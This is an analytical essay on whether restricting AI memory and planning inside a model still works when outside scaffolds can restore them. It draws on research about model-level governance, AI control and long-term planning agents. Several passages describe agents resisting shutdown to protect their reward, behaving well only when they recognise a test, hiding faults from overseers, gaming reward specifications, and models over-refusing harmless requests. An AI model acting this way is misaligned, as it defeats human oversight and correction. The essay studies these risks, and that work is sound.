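The baseline should also account for failures that the restriction did not cause. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which studies how safety training affects different languages, compares answers after the training with a matched baseline, so that a model's existing weakness in a language is not attributed to the training. In the office example, the assistant fails at 20 of every 100 moves even with its own memory, so the wipe did not cause those failures.

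### Whose usefulness and whose harm

Average usefulness includes customers who never install a scaffold, while harm may depend on a few people who will try every scaffold they can find. Suppose 600 of 1,000 customers install the notebook and each recovers 80% of what they lost, so that v is 0.48 across all customers. If five customers account for nearly all the expected harm, and each builds something better than the notebook, h might be 0.95. Protection per unit of cost then falls to about a tenth of its original level, while the 400 customers who didn't install the notebook recover none of what they lost.

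Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, recommend that developers ask what a person with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. What only the most skilled people can get out of it at first, many more can soon get too, because a complicated scaffold takes expertise to design but the design spreads freely once it is known. Accidental harm, however, depends on ordinary users. If the danger is that a long-running assistant slowly drifts from its instructions, the 600 people with notebooks matter more than the five.

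Users' losses also differ from the developer's. A manager who buys the notebook from a memory company still pays the developer for every call, and resending old notes may increase her bill. The developer loses little revenue beyond what it could have charged for its own memory. If she moves to a rival whose assistant remembers things, the developer loses a customer, though she may lose almost nothing. Leike expected even a 10% tax to be prohibitive in some markets, because customers can switch models easily. He noted that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which were more widely adopted, though he added that the products differed in other ways.

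A developer can afford a much higher tax on its own research than on its products. In Leike's example, automated alignment work would cost 1% as much as developing the next model, so a tax of 1,000% would raise that to only 11%. A developer could therefore tolerate a restriction in its own research that could be ruinous in a product.

### How long a figure lasts

Scaffolds improve after the developer has finished testing. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) advised evaluators to test for dangerous capabilities with the best enhancements available and to treat the result as a lower bound. They also proposed a safety buffer, which means applying protective measures before a model reaches a concerning level of capability. Developers cannot predict every scaffold outsiders will build. Goemans and colleagues suggest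 that developers watch public leaderboards and code-sharing sites and retest models when new techniques appear.

Estimates of both shares can become outdated. Suppose that a year after the first tests the notebook completes 75 moves instead of 70, so v rises from 0.8 to 0.9. Its users have also learned to do more harm with it, so h rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The net cost halves, but protection falls by two-thirds, from 4.8 to 1.6, so the ratio drops from 0.48 to 0.32.

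A restriction meant to give a developer time to build safeguards protects fully only until a good substitute appears. If a developer withholds memory for a year, and a notebook with both shares at 0.8 comes out after two months, the restriction removes about 2.7 units of harm over the year instead of 8. Half of that reduction comes in the first two months. Unless its safeguards are ready by then, the developer has only a fifth of the full protection while it finishes them.

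### Units

The simplest unit is the benchmark point. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. Points are easy to obtain but hard to compare, since five points on one test may represent much more ability than five on another. Young's *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (2026) instead treats safety and each capability as directions in the space of numbers inside a model. The tax rate is 0 if the safety direction is at right angles to all the capability directions, and 1 if it lies entirely within the space they span. This geometric measure might let developers predict a tax before training, but it does not apply to a nightly wipe, which leaves the inside of the model unchanged.

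Leike preferred to measure the tax as the extra computing the safer model needs to reach the same score. If the model has to produce two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the computing, a tax of 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of tasks and one on the rest, it produces 1.3 answers per task on average, a tax of 30%. (Leike gives 40% because he counts all four answers, including the one the model would have produced anyway.) By this measure, the voting method in the earlier example, which took just over three calls per step, carries a tax of just over 200%.

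Comparing prices at equal score is useful to a buyer and reveals costs that points leave out. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that a small change to an agent's prompt raised its average score in most tests on interactive puzzles and mazes, but the agent also cost more to run. The researchers could not tell whether the agent had used its information better or had just done more computing. Suppose the notebook's subscription and extra tokens are worth five completed moves to the manager. Her net cost is then 15 instead of 10, and v is 0.7.

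This unit can't measure the gap when no amount of money would close it. For example, an assistant that keeps no memory between conversations could produce a thousand answers and still have no record of what the landlord said on Monday.

Davidson and colleagues introduced a third unit, compute-equivalent gain, which expresses an improvement as the extra training that would have achieved the same thing. The calculation has four steps:

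1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of computing T.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the performance again.
3. Estimate the amount of computing T′ that would train a plain model to reach the higher score.
4. Divide T′ by T.

A gain of 5 means the enhancement helped as much as training the model with five times the compute would have. Davidson and colleagues applied the method to published results for enhancements that included tools, prompts, scaffolds and further training. Most had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Any further training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Running costs rose by anywhere from nothing to a hundredfold or more.

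One example is a method that lets a model look up similar text while it predicts the next word. On one dataset, a model with 172 million parameters and this lookup did better than a model with 7.5 billion parameters and no lookup. Both had trained on the same amount of text, so training compute was proportional to model size, and the lookup improved performance by as much as at least a 43-fold increase in training compute would have. On two other datasets, the lookup made almost no difference. Adding it also required retraining, which an outsider could do only with an open-weight model.

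A scaffold called LATS comes closer to what outsiders can build. It has a model explore a tree of possible solutions, test them and reflect on failures. With it, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt on a programming test. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had used ten times as much training compute, which implies that LATS helped as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute. However, LATS made about 80 times as many model calls as answering directly.

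These figures are out of date, since they describe models from 2023 and earlier. They were also rough at the time. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and did not have much confidence in any single estimate. Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method does best, and a huge gain, such as the estimate of 1.2 million for mathematics, can simply mean that extra training does little for that task.

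A scaffold can replace extra reasoning as well as training. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes an experiment on modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders). A model trained to write out longer reasoning matched and eventually beat a model that reasoned more briefly but had a scaffold to search for good answers. In this experiment, longer reasoning made up for the lack of a scaffold without the need for a larger model.

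Compute-equivalent gain is least useful for the kind of restriction in the office example. Davidson and colleagues warned that the measure is meaningless when a bare model cannot do a task at all, and they gave storing memories as an example. No amount of training would give a model the date when a particular landlord will hand over the keys. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing agent scaffolds with each other instead. For withheld memory, that means comparing the share of tasks completed with the developer's version and with the outsider's, and stating what each costs to run.

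## Whether it is worth restricting the model alone

A developer that withholds memory controls its own model and service, but not what the office manager, or a company she pays, builds around them. Some researchers conclude that restricting the model alone is becoming less effective. Others think it still prevents a good deal of harm, because substitutes are imperfect, take effort to build and arrive late. Few people in either group would rely on one kind of measure, so they disagree mostly about how much restricting the model still helps.

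### Capability added after training

Goemans and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind and the rest at the Centre for the Governance of AI, use the term "model-level governance" for safety measures that depend on what a model itself can do. These include testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, protecting its parameters from theft, and training it to refuse harmful requests. Such measures work best if a model's abilities come mainly from the data and computing used to train it. Very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so governments and those companies have concentrated their safety efforts on the training stage.

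The researchers argue that a growing share of capability now comes from outside the model, and they describe three kinds of "non-model gain". One of these, inference gain, comes from using more computing power when a model answers. One such technique let Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2, another open-weight model, beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using roughly twice as many tokens. A developer that restricts its own model relies on that model being ahead of those it cannot restrict, and extra computing power narrows that lead.

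Systems gain comes from software, such as memory layers and agent loops, and from tools, prompts and narrow further training. Google's Big Sleep, a language model equipped with a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's makers. Google built that system itself, but outside teams have built others that search for flaws. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it for espionage.

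Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers don't have, such as classified data on software flaws or dangerous pathogens. Few organisations hold such assets, so asset gain matters less for an ordinary restriction on memory.

A company that keeps a model's parameters on its own servers still cannot recall a scaffold that someone else has published. Goemans and colleagues expect scaffolds to become harder to foresee as models improve. Simple additions, such as a standard search tool, help a strong model less than a weak one, while complicated arrangements of many calls and tools can help a strong model more. Anthropic's finding that persistent files improved Fable 5's card play more than an older model's fits that pattern. If the pattern holds generally, developers will find third-party scaffolds hardest to anticipate for their best models.

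The researchers concede that most software built on frontier models adds nothing dangerous, and they want oversight of powerful systems and their builders to supplement work on the model. A model developer like Google has an obvious interest in sharing responsibility with the companies that build on its models, but Big Sleep and the espionage scaffold are real cases and would be equally strong evidence if a critic of Google had listed them.

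Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reach a similar conclusion because a model often lacks the information to tell whether a request is harmful. A phishing email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks someone to click on a link may look like ordinary office correspondence, because the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which is not part of the model's input. The only sure way to stop a model from writing phishing emails would be to stop it from writing any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of malicious sites.

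A developer that wipes its model's memory every night doesn't have to distinguish a fraudster from an office manager, because the wipe prevents both from keeping notes in the model, though every user loses a useful feature. Once both can buy a third-party scaffold that stores notes, the wipe stops neither of them, and the developer again has to tell them apart.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a May 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts many of their points but rejects their general rule, arguing that some safety measures make sense on the model and others on the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Memory is almost the opposite, because it is harmless on its own and useful in almost any long project, good or bad.

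### Why tools turn into agents

Customers also have a reason to undo restrictions. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern considers building only tool AIs, which supply information and leave every action to a person. This is a much stricter limit than a nightly wipe. Gwern argues that people will keep turning tools into agents, which take actions themselves, because agents are worth more to them.

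Part of the reason is speed. Suppose the assistant prepares orders for the office move and the manager approves each one, and her approvals take half the total time. If her approvals take a share a of the time and the rest of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by:

1 / (a + (1 − a)/s)

When a is one half, an assistant that works ten times as fast makes the whole job only 1.8 times as fast, and no assistant, however fast, can more than double the job's speed. This is Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing. After the tenfold improvement, the manager's approvals take up 91% of the job's time, so she has a much stronger reason to stop giving them. Gwern makes the same point about a trading firm whose human overseer causes half the delay.

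People can also become the weak part of a joint system. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, the humans at first chose most of the moves. Later they picked among the programs' suggestions, and by around 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games.

The essay's other main argument is that being able to act makes a system better at thinking. An agent can choose which data to look at, how long to compute and when to consult an external memory. It can also choose to do nothing, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when action doesn't help.

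Gwern is mostly discussing systems that learned to act through reinforcement learning, so this argument doesn't show that a tool in somebody else's loop will match a trained agent. The argument about demand applies more easily to scaffolds. The office manager wants her firm moved into its new building, and good advice about removal companies is only a step towards that. If the developer won't sell her an assistant that remembers, another company has a reason to sell her one.

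The essay acknowledges that laws and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the change. So far its prediction about demand looks right, since the leading developers now sell memory and long runs themselves. That doesn't show that restrictions are pointless, because a restriction that users take two years to get around still provides two years of protection.

### What a substitute cannot easily supply

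People who defend restrictions argue that the base model still limits what any scaffold can do. For example, a notebook containing every clause in a lease won't help much if the model cannot recognize that two of the clauses conflict. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), which studies how agents fail as tasks get longer, notes that a long context window does not by itself fix reasoning over long stretches of text. Goemans and colleagues also address this objection, acknowledging that Big Sleep and other well-known scaffolds used models at or near the frontier, which suggests that control of the model still matters most.

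They reply that scaffolds can make weaker models more capable even when they barely improve the best ones. Suppose that some dangerous project requires a score of 80 on an imaginary scale of ability. The best restricted model scores 90, and a model that anyone can download scores 65. A new scaffold adds 5 points to the first and 20 to the second, raising them to 95 and 85. The best available system has barely improved, but anyone with a suitable computer could now carry out the project, whereas before only people with access to the best model could.

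This is a good answer when the danger requires a fixed level of ability, as many kinds of fraud do. It is weaker when only the most capable models pose the danger. If the worry is that a very able assistant might pursue its own plan for weeks, a better scaffold on a mediocre model may not matter, and the developer of the very able model still controls it.

A substitute also costs money and takes skill to choose. *Efficient Agents* (2025), which measures what agents gain from extra computing, varied the maximum number of steps from 4 to 8 to 12 and found that more steps improved performance considerably up to a point, then only added cost. Generating several candidates and keeping the best also raised costs out of proportion to the gain.

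A buyer also can't assume that a popular scaffold is a good one. *CEO-Bench* (2026), which has agents run a simulated business, first used its own minimal harness, then tried Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Both models took far fewer turns per simulated day in their developers' harnesses, and both did worse. This supports the view that building a substitute scaffold takes skill. But the better harness was very simple, so someone who knows what to build may not have to spend much.

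In *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) defend making attacks harder as a goal in itself. Some critics say that developers cannot remove a dangerous ability from a large model without damaging its general reasoning. The researchers answer that even partial removal greatly reduces the threat from most realistic attackers, who have limited resources, though it may not stop an attacker with unlimited money and full access to the model.

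Goemans and colleagues point to cases in which people with few resources built effective scaffolds. Memory seems especially easy to add, because companies such as Mem0 and Zep already sell finished products for it. A scaffold may be harder to build for a month-long project whose work also needs careful checking.

### Delay and default settings

Temporary protection can be worth having if somebody uses the time it provides. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Toner writes that the frontier of AI keeps moving and gets more expensive to reach, while any fixed level of ability rapidly gets cheaper. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Trying to keep a fixed ability from everyone forever would therefore require increasingly intrusive surveillance and still fail.

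Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a frontier model gaining a dangerous ability and the public getting that ability. In that time, power grid operators could improve their security, and health authorities could stockpile protective equipment and prepare vaccines. She supports modest delays that lengthen the buffer, such as keeping a new model private for a time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats adaptation as a complement to restricting what models can do.

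Scaffolds make the buffer less reliable. Toner warns that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders who had planned on two years might then get two months, because nobody would have to train a new model first. Her argument covers only misuse by people. She is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape control, because society has no experience with them. To address that risk, a developer would have to use the delay to improve its own safeguards, as OpenAI did when it paused its long-running model.

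Some people think delay can make things worse. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that language models can draw up plans for anyone who asks, even if they don't pursue goals themselves. If society restricts agents while those planners keep improving, the first powerful agent will have access to much better plans than an earlier one would have had. The post therefore considers speeding up agents and slowing down the planning tools. Similarly, after five years of brilliant but forgetful assistants, people might suddenly get an excellent memory layer, with no chance to learn its effects gradually.

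That happens only if the restriction holds for a long time and then fails suddenly. If mediocre notebooks have been available all along, people will have had some of the experience they need, though there will also have been less delay. A developer can reduce the jump by relaxing its limits in steps, as Microsoft did with Bing.

Default settings are another reason to expect some lasting protection. Many people use software as it comes, and the office manager's colleagues may just open the assistant every morning and start again. If so, a wipe would still prevent many accidents caused by accumulated errors, even though anyone could work around it. People planning serious harm are the least likely to keep the default. It is plausible that most others would, but this is inferred from how people treat other software, not from a count of how many add outside memory to a model. A third party can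 also change the default for a whole group. If the firm buys an office assistant that another company built on the restricted model with memory included, the staff will use that memory without choosing to install a scaffold.

### Hard limits at several layers

Siddiqui and colleagues make a broader case for restrictions. They distinguish alignment, which aims to make a model follow people's intentions and values, from capability control, which limits what the model can do. Alignment depends on context, since a question about poison may be fine in a classroom but criminal elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control rules out some outputs whatever the context, such as detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal.

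Developers can restrict a model's capabilities at three layers. They can filter the training data, but they have to find nearly all the relevant material, and the model may still work out what they removed. They can train the model to refuse or to unlearn something, though this mostly suppresses the ability, and further training can bring it back. Or they can put filters, monitors and access rules around the finished model. Access rules can sometimes guarantee, for example, that an assistant can't use a bank account after it has read an untrustworthy document. But people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can remove all these outer protections. Because each layer has different weaknesses, Siddiqui and colleagues want developers to use all three.

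Memory is hard to withhold partly because a nightly wipe neither suppresses nor removes the model's ability to read notes and act on them. Whoever keeps the notes doesn't need a trick to get past a refusal, because the model is only reading text. Persistence takes little more than reading, summarising and writing, and a language model without those skills would be of little use.

A developer could try to restrict the model more deeply by leaving long projects out of its training data, or by training it to ignore notes from earlier sessions. The model would then probably also be bad at using a handover note from a human colleague. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with virology, where knowledge that helps people develop vaccines can also help them make pathogens.

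Third-party scaffolds also weaken access rules, the most dependable of the proposed controls. When an outsider's software runs the tools, the developer can still filter the text going into and out of its model, but whoever runs the scaffold decides whether the assistant may use a firm's bank account. The developer therefore only partly controls the access rules, and their strength can vary with who builds the software.

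The researchers also suspect that capability control causes most of the performance loss people attribute to alignment. They point to models that refuse harmless requests, which looks more like an overly broad restriction than a failure to understand what the user wants. This is a conjecture, because current training combines alignment with capability control, making their effects on performance hard to separate. If it is right, restrictions account for most of the performance lost in making a model safe, and developers have more reason to check that outsiders haven't undone them.

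### Not building capable long-term planners

Other researchers would rather stop developers from creating certain systems at all. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues propose that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. According to the host of a Center for AI Policy podcast on which Cohen appeared, the article defines such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon.

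The main worry is about agents trained by reinforcement learning. Cohen argued in the interview that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind is likely to be extremely good at maximising its reward. To maximise it fully, he said, the agent would have to eliminate anything that might interrupt it, including people who could switch it off or withhold the reward. This conclusion applies only if the agent has some way of taking control and is capable enough to find it. Cohen accepted that some long-term planners could be entirely benign, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to build them reliably.

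Testing is a poor way to find out which kind of agent a developer has. An agent given a real opportunity to escape may take it. A fake opportunity works as a test only until an agent recognises it and behaves well in order to pass. Cohen pointed out that even years of encouraging results from such tests would be irrelevant to the first agent that recognised them as tests.

Nobody can directly measure how dangerous a planned system will be, so a law would have to rely on proxies. Cohen suggested a list of worrying abilities and a limit on training compute. He expected such a law to cover some harmless systems. Better research would reduce their number, he said, but society couldn't safely wait for it. He would exempt systems that only imitate people, because he thinks even a very good imitation of a human will act much as a human would.

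Scaffolds weaken this proposal less than they weaken a nightly wipe, because a memory layer can restore notes that a developer deleted but not training that never took place. Still, a scaffold could meet the article's definition by itself. A short program could ask an ordinary model for ten plans, ask it which one would best serve a goal a year from now, and carry out that plan. The program needs almost no training compute, so a compute limit would miss it even if the law's wording covered it.

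A scaffolded system would less clearly have the incentive Cohen fears, since nobody would have trained its parts on rewards a year away. The exemption for imitators would also cover less than it did in 2024, when Cohen described chatbots as weak reinforcement learners whose strength came mainly from imitating human text. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning to teach models to reason and use tools.

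Cohen has also proposed a more limited design, in which the agent works with a person in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it gets before the door opens, so it would gain nothing from influencing the outside world. He said people could build this, but it would be inconvenient for some purposes because the agent couldn't interact quickly with the wider economy.

### Would a limit on very long plans be almost free?

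Many accounts of AI seizing control involve plans whose benefits come only in the distant future. Hardly anybody would pay more for an AI because it could plan a billion years ahead, so, the argument goes, a developer that could rule out such plans would make its AI safer and lose almost nothing that customers value.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that short-term systems will supply the vast majority of AI's power. Engineers and scientists mostly produce things that others can judge, such as a program or a bridge design, while heads of companies and countries set strategies that nobody can assess with confidence until years later. The world is so chaotic that beyond some point even an excellent planner predicts little better than simple rules of thumb, so extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. An AI engineer should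 therefore be more useful than an AI chief executive.

As supporting evidence they cite cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. This evidence is weak because boards choose executives for experience and many qualities besides test scores, and the high pay could equally mean that small differences in ability matter a great deal in top jobs.

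*CEO-Bench* gives the essay some newer support. When it shortened its simulation from 500 days to 50 and told the agents to maximise their cash over that period, none of the models tested finished with more cash than it started with. But this was a fairly short-term goal, the kind Barak and Edelman expected AI to be good at. Fifty days may also be too short for a business to earn back what it invests.

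The larger difficulty is where to set the limit. Planning ability is valuable over timescales from minutes to years, so a limit of a week may rule out a lot of valuable work, such as the month-long office move, even though a limit of a billion years would rule out none. Developers advertise how long their models can work without help, which suggests that customers would notice a limit of a few days.

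A precise limit is also hard to set. A common way to make a learning agent short-sighted is to discount later rewards. If each day's delay multiplies a reward by 0.97, a reward 90 days away counts for about 6% of its full value, and one a year away for less than one part in 60,000. But a reward 30 days away, at the end of the office move, also counts for only 40%. Discounting makes distant goals less attractive without ruling them out, so a large enough reward a year away could still influence the agent.

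*MONA* (2025) describes a more careful method, which trains an agent to look only a short way ahead while an overseer approves steps that seem good for the future. The foresight comes from the overseer, so the agent has no incentive to learn a long series of moves that cheats the reward. The paper describes adjusting the agent's horizon as a way to trade safety against performance, but also gives an example where an agent that looks further ahead earns less reward in total. The method can't guarantee that a short-sighted agent will never stumble on a long-term cheat, though the paper describes this as very unlikely.

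In practice the method can make an agent much less capable. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the approach in a small test environment, but replaced ideal approval with approval from a trained program. The agent remained safe but lost much of its capability, perhaps because the noisy approval discouraged useful behaviour along with cheating. The researchers regard this as an engineering problem rather than a refutation, but it is evidence against the claim that shorter horizons barely reduce capability.

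Short-sighted choices can reduce an agent's accuracy even on tasks that take only a few steps. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested agents that answered questions by following links through a network of facts. The researchers kept the model the same and changed only how it chose its path. When it took whichever step looked best at the time, accuracy fell rapidly as the required path grew longer, and looking ahead helped. The first step mattered most. All the strategies did equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all of them failed when the forced step was attractive but wrong.

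That experiment shows that a limit on planning can make a model much less useful, but the researchers added the lookahead without altering the model, so an outsider could do the same. The limit might therefore set back customers who obey it much more than those who don't.

A short limit on how far ahead an agent plans may protect people less than it seems to. An agent with a three-month plan that expects humans to interfere in the second month still has a reason to stop them. Training can also lengthen the horizon by accident. Suppose a developer rewards a programming assistant for code that causes no complaints on its first day, and the assistant learns to hide faults for a day. A month later the developer discovers this and penalises it. The assistant may then learn to write honest code, or to hide faults for more than a month. Repeated corrections could therefore favour systems with longer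 and longer plans. Where the faults hurt the company responsible, it would probably notice them and pay for a better fix, especially since hiding faults for so long is difficult. This is less likely where the faults mostly hurt other people.

A limit of decades might well leave the model almost as useful, but it would protect only against very slow plans. Shortening the limit to days would address much more of the danger but also remove much of what customers pay for.

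### Three questions of fact

People who disagree about restricting the model often have different restrictions and harms in mind. For any particular restriction, the argument is mostly about how much of the lost capability a scaffold restores, whether it also restores the danger, and whether anyone can keep people from getting the scaffold.

If outside memory recovered only a tenth of the usefulness lost when a model's memory is wiped, defenders of restrictions would be right that the developer still controls most of what matters, though users would still lose nearly all of that usefulness. If it recovered nine tenths, the wipe would mostly inconvenience people without outside memory. The fraction may vary by task, because a list of suppliers is easier to restore than good judgement over a month.

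A high figure would not measure how much danger had returned. Any working notebook helps a fraudster keep track of his victims. But if the danger comes from an incentive that a model acquires through training on long-term reward, as Cohen and colleagues fear, adding a notebook to a model without that training might restore much of the usefulness but little of the danger.

Even a scaffold that restored every withheld capability would do limited harm if a developer or a government could keep it from people likely to misuse it. Cohen and colleagues want controls on large amounts of computing power, which is much harder to copy than software. But the office manager's notebook requires only a text file and a way to send messages to the model, and the developer controls only the second.

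## Whether memory and planning are safer outside the model

On day 20, the office manager can open her text file, find and correct the wrong handover date, and delete a remark about a colleague's illness that nobody meant to keep. She could do none of this if the assistant held the same information in its parameters or its native state. Some researchers conclude that if AI systems are going to remember things and make long plans, the memories and plans are better kept in readable text and ordinary code than inside the model. If they are right, a scaffold that replaces a withheld capability could serve the restriction's purpose, because it would restore more of the capability's usefulness than of its danger.

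### Agents made of readable parts

Christiano argued in 2023 that memory and planning are safer outside the model, while encouraging a team that tested language models to publish more about how well the models worked as agents. An agent such as AutoGPT pursues a goal in steps, and at each one the model suggests an action that a person who understood the goal would probably approve. Nobody has to define success as a number, so there is no score for the system to exploit. If a developer trained an office assistant as a single unit to maximise "boxes delivered on time", it might learn to mark boxes as delivered when they weren't. If the assistant instead writes a plan and hands each item to a separate model call, the manager can check the work and intervene at several points.

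Good scaffolding also lets people reach a given level of ability with a weaker model. Christiano argued that the risk of a model only pretending to share its developer's aims depends on the complexity of whatever the developer trains as one piece. A smaller model inside a larger readable structure should therefore be safer than a bigger model with the same total ability. This comparison holds ability fixed, so it favours a notebook over equally effective built-in memory but doesn't show that a notebook is safer than no memory.

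His other argument was about timing. In 2023 companies were spending billions on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, cheap improvements would go unused, and anyone who later invested in them could make existing models much more capable at once. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, because the easy improvements would be gone. He also guessed that a day would be worth about twice as much once AI was powerful, since more people would then be working on the risks with better evidence. If a fraction c of the day comes back later, and a later day is worth w times as much as one now, the trade pays off when:

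c × w > 1

Christiano's guesses give exactly 1, which fits his description of himself as ambivalent. He thought values of c from 0 to 0.9 were reasonable. At 0.9, a later day would need to be only slightly more valuable than a present one for the trade to be worthwhile, and at 0 it never is. One commenter replied that practice with weak agents also teaches people how to build strong ones. The gap that worried Christiano has since narrowed, because the leading developers now build and sell agents themselves.

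### Transparency by construction

In 2023, Cotton-Barratt described three ways an agent built on a language model could come to pursue goals. The model might imitate a goal-directed person from its training text. Training might reward it for getting things done, in which case nobody can be sure what goals it has acquired. Or a programmer might write the goal into a scaffold, which prompts the model for plans and passes the steps to further model calls. Cotton-Barratt preferred scaffolding because overseers can read all of the system's written reasoning and rewrite its goals, although they cannot read how the model produces each sentence.

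Mixing these sources is risky because a model that has acquired its own goals in training may have a reason to misrepresent its thinking in the text that people rely on. Cotton-Barratt therefore suggested training models to give truthful and helpful answers to limited questions, but not to achieve results in the world.

A company that automatically tries thousands of scaffolds on one task and keeps the best performer might select one whose parts pursue the goal in ways that their messages don't reveal. Testing on a wide variety of tasks makes this less likely, but many third-party builders have little reason to take this precaution because their customers pay for results.

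### A plan that could not stay secret

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), make the strongest claims. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town where each character combines a language model with a file of sentences. The file records what the character has seen, what it has concluded and what it plans to do. Each day the software gives important memories to the model, which writes a plan for the next day. One character decided to run in a local election and spent the day asking neighbours for their votes.

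Goals written in ordinary language avoid some well-known failures. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The robot learned to flip the red block over instead. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that a language agent can be told to stack the blocks, and its model distinguishes stacking a block from flipping it.

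They try to put a number on the benefit. An earlier estimate by Carlsmith multiplied four probabilities, all on the assumption that somebody builds AI with general human-level abilities: that safe systems are much harder to build than equally useful unsafe ones (0.4), that some systems then seek power (0.65), that they permanently disempower humanity (0.4), and that this is an existential catastrophe (0.95). The product is about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents reduce the first and third probabilities "very substantially" and the second moderately. If that means dividing by ten and by two, the result is:

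0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05%

If "very substantially" means cutting the first and third by half and the second by a quarter, the result is about 1.9%, which makes catastrophe about five times less likely. The other reading makes it 200 times less likely. The result depends heavily on how "very substantially" is read, and neither figure is based on a measurement.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that even if the underlying model developed goals of its own, it could not pursue a long plan in secret. Its parameters don't change while the agent runs, so it would have to store the plan in the agent's memory, where it would not be secret. They also say that the model isn't told that its answers control an agent, so it has no reason to mislead anyone. They conclude that the safest path may be to improve agents' memory and tools rather than the model's reasoning, and to have a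 weaker model check each plan. This comes close to recommending the agent memory products that companies such as Mem0 and Letta sell.

A commenter on the online version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper asked why it did not discuss the security of the underlying model, since Christiano had worried about attacks on the model in a similar design and proposed expensive remedies. Yum (2024) objected that agents which are easy to align are also useful to malicious people. Kirk-Giannini replied that the paper's central claim concerned only humans losing control of AI. The argument therefore does not show that keeping memory outside the model prevents misuse such as fraud.

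### Habryka's objections

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where researchers discuss AI risk, challenged Christiano's view soon after Christiano published it. Habryka agreed that people should share information about what models can do but doubted that future agents would be made of readable parts.

At the time, splitting a task among several model calls seemed to add little. AutoGPT did not really work, and Habryka knew of no natural task where splitting the work beat a single well-written prompt. When he used an AI system for programming, it usually produced the answer in one go, without recognisable human steps. Another participant cited Voyager, a Minecraft agent whose developers had shown that its separate components mattered, and Habryka accepted it as a good example.

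He also expected companies to train agents end to end, rewarding the whole system for finishing complicated tasks. He thought this would be one of the worst ways to build agents because the results would be hard to inspect or align. He expected reasoning to move inside the model, making its written chain of thought a less faithful record of how it reached an answer.

Christiano replied that he was defending better scaffolding, not end-to-end training. He noted that models did much better when they wrote out their reasoning, apparently by copying how people reason in writing. He predicted that the gap between instant answers and those reached with written reasoning, tools or divided tasks would keep growing, even as models learned to answer any fixed set of questions instantly. He gave a 50% chance that dividing a task so that each model call saw only its own part would help about as much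 as written reasoning. He guessed that end-to-end training would improve agents only marginally, and that agents trained that way would still use human tools and break work into pieces that people could at least superficially understand.

### Which predictions have held

Habryka was right about training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models trained with reinforcement learning to try different strategies and correct their mistakes, and OpenAI also trained Astra specifically for professional work. Developers change many things at once, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from this training, but "marginal" now looks like a poor guess. Christiano was right that these agents would keep using human tools. Astra fills in web forms, edits spreadsheets and writes ordinary programs.

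The evidence on dividing tasks is mixed. Dividing them worked for MAKER's million-move puzzle, where somebody could specify every step in advance, but Brilliantov and colleagues found no significant gain from teams of agents on the more open-ended job of building machine-learning systems.

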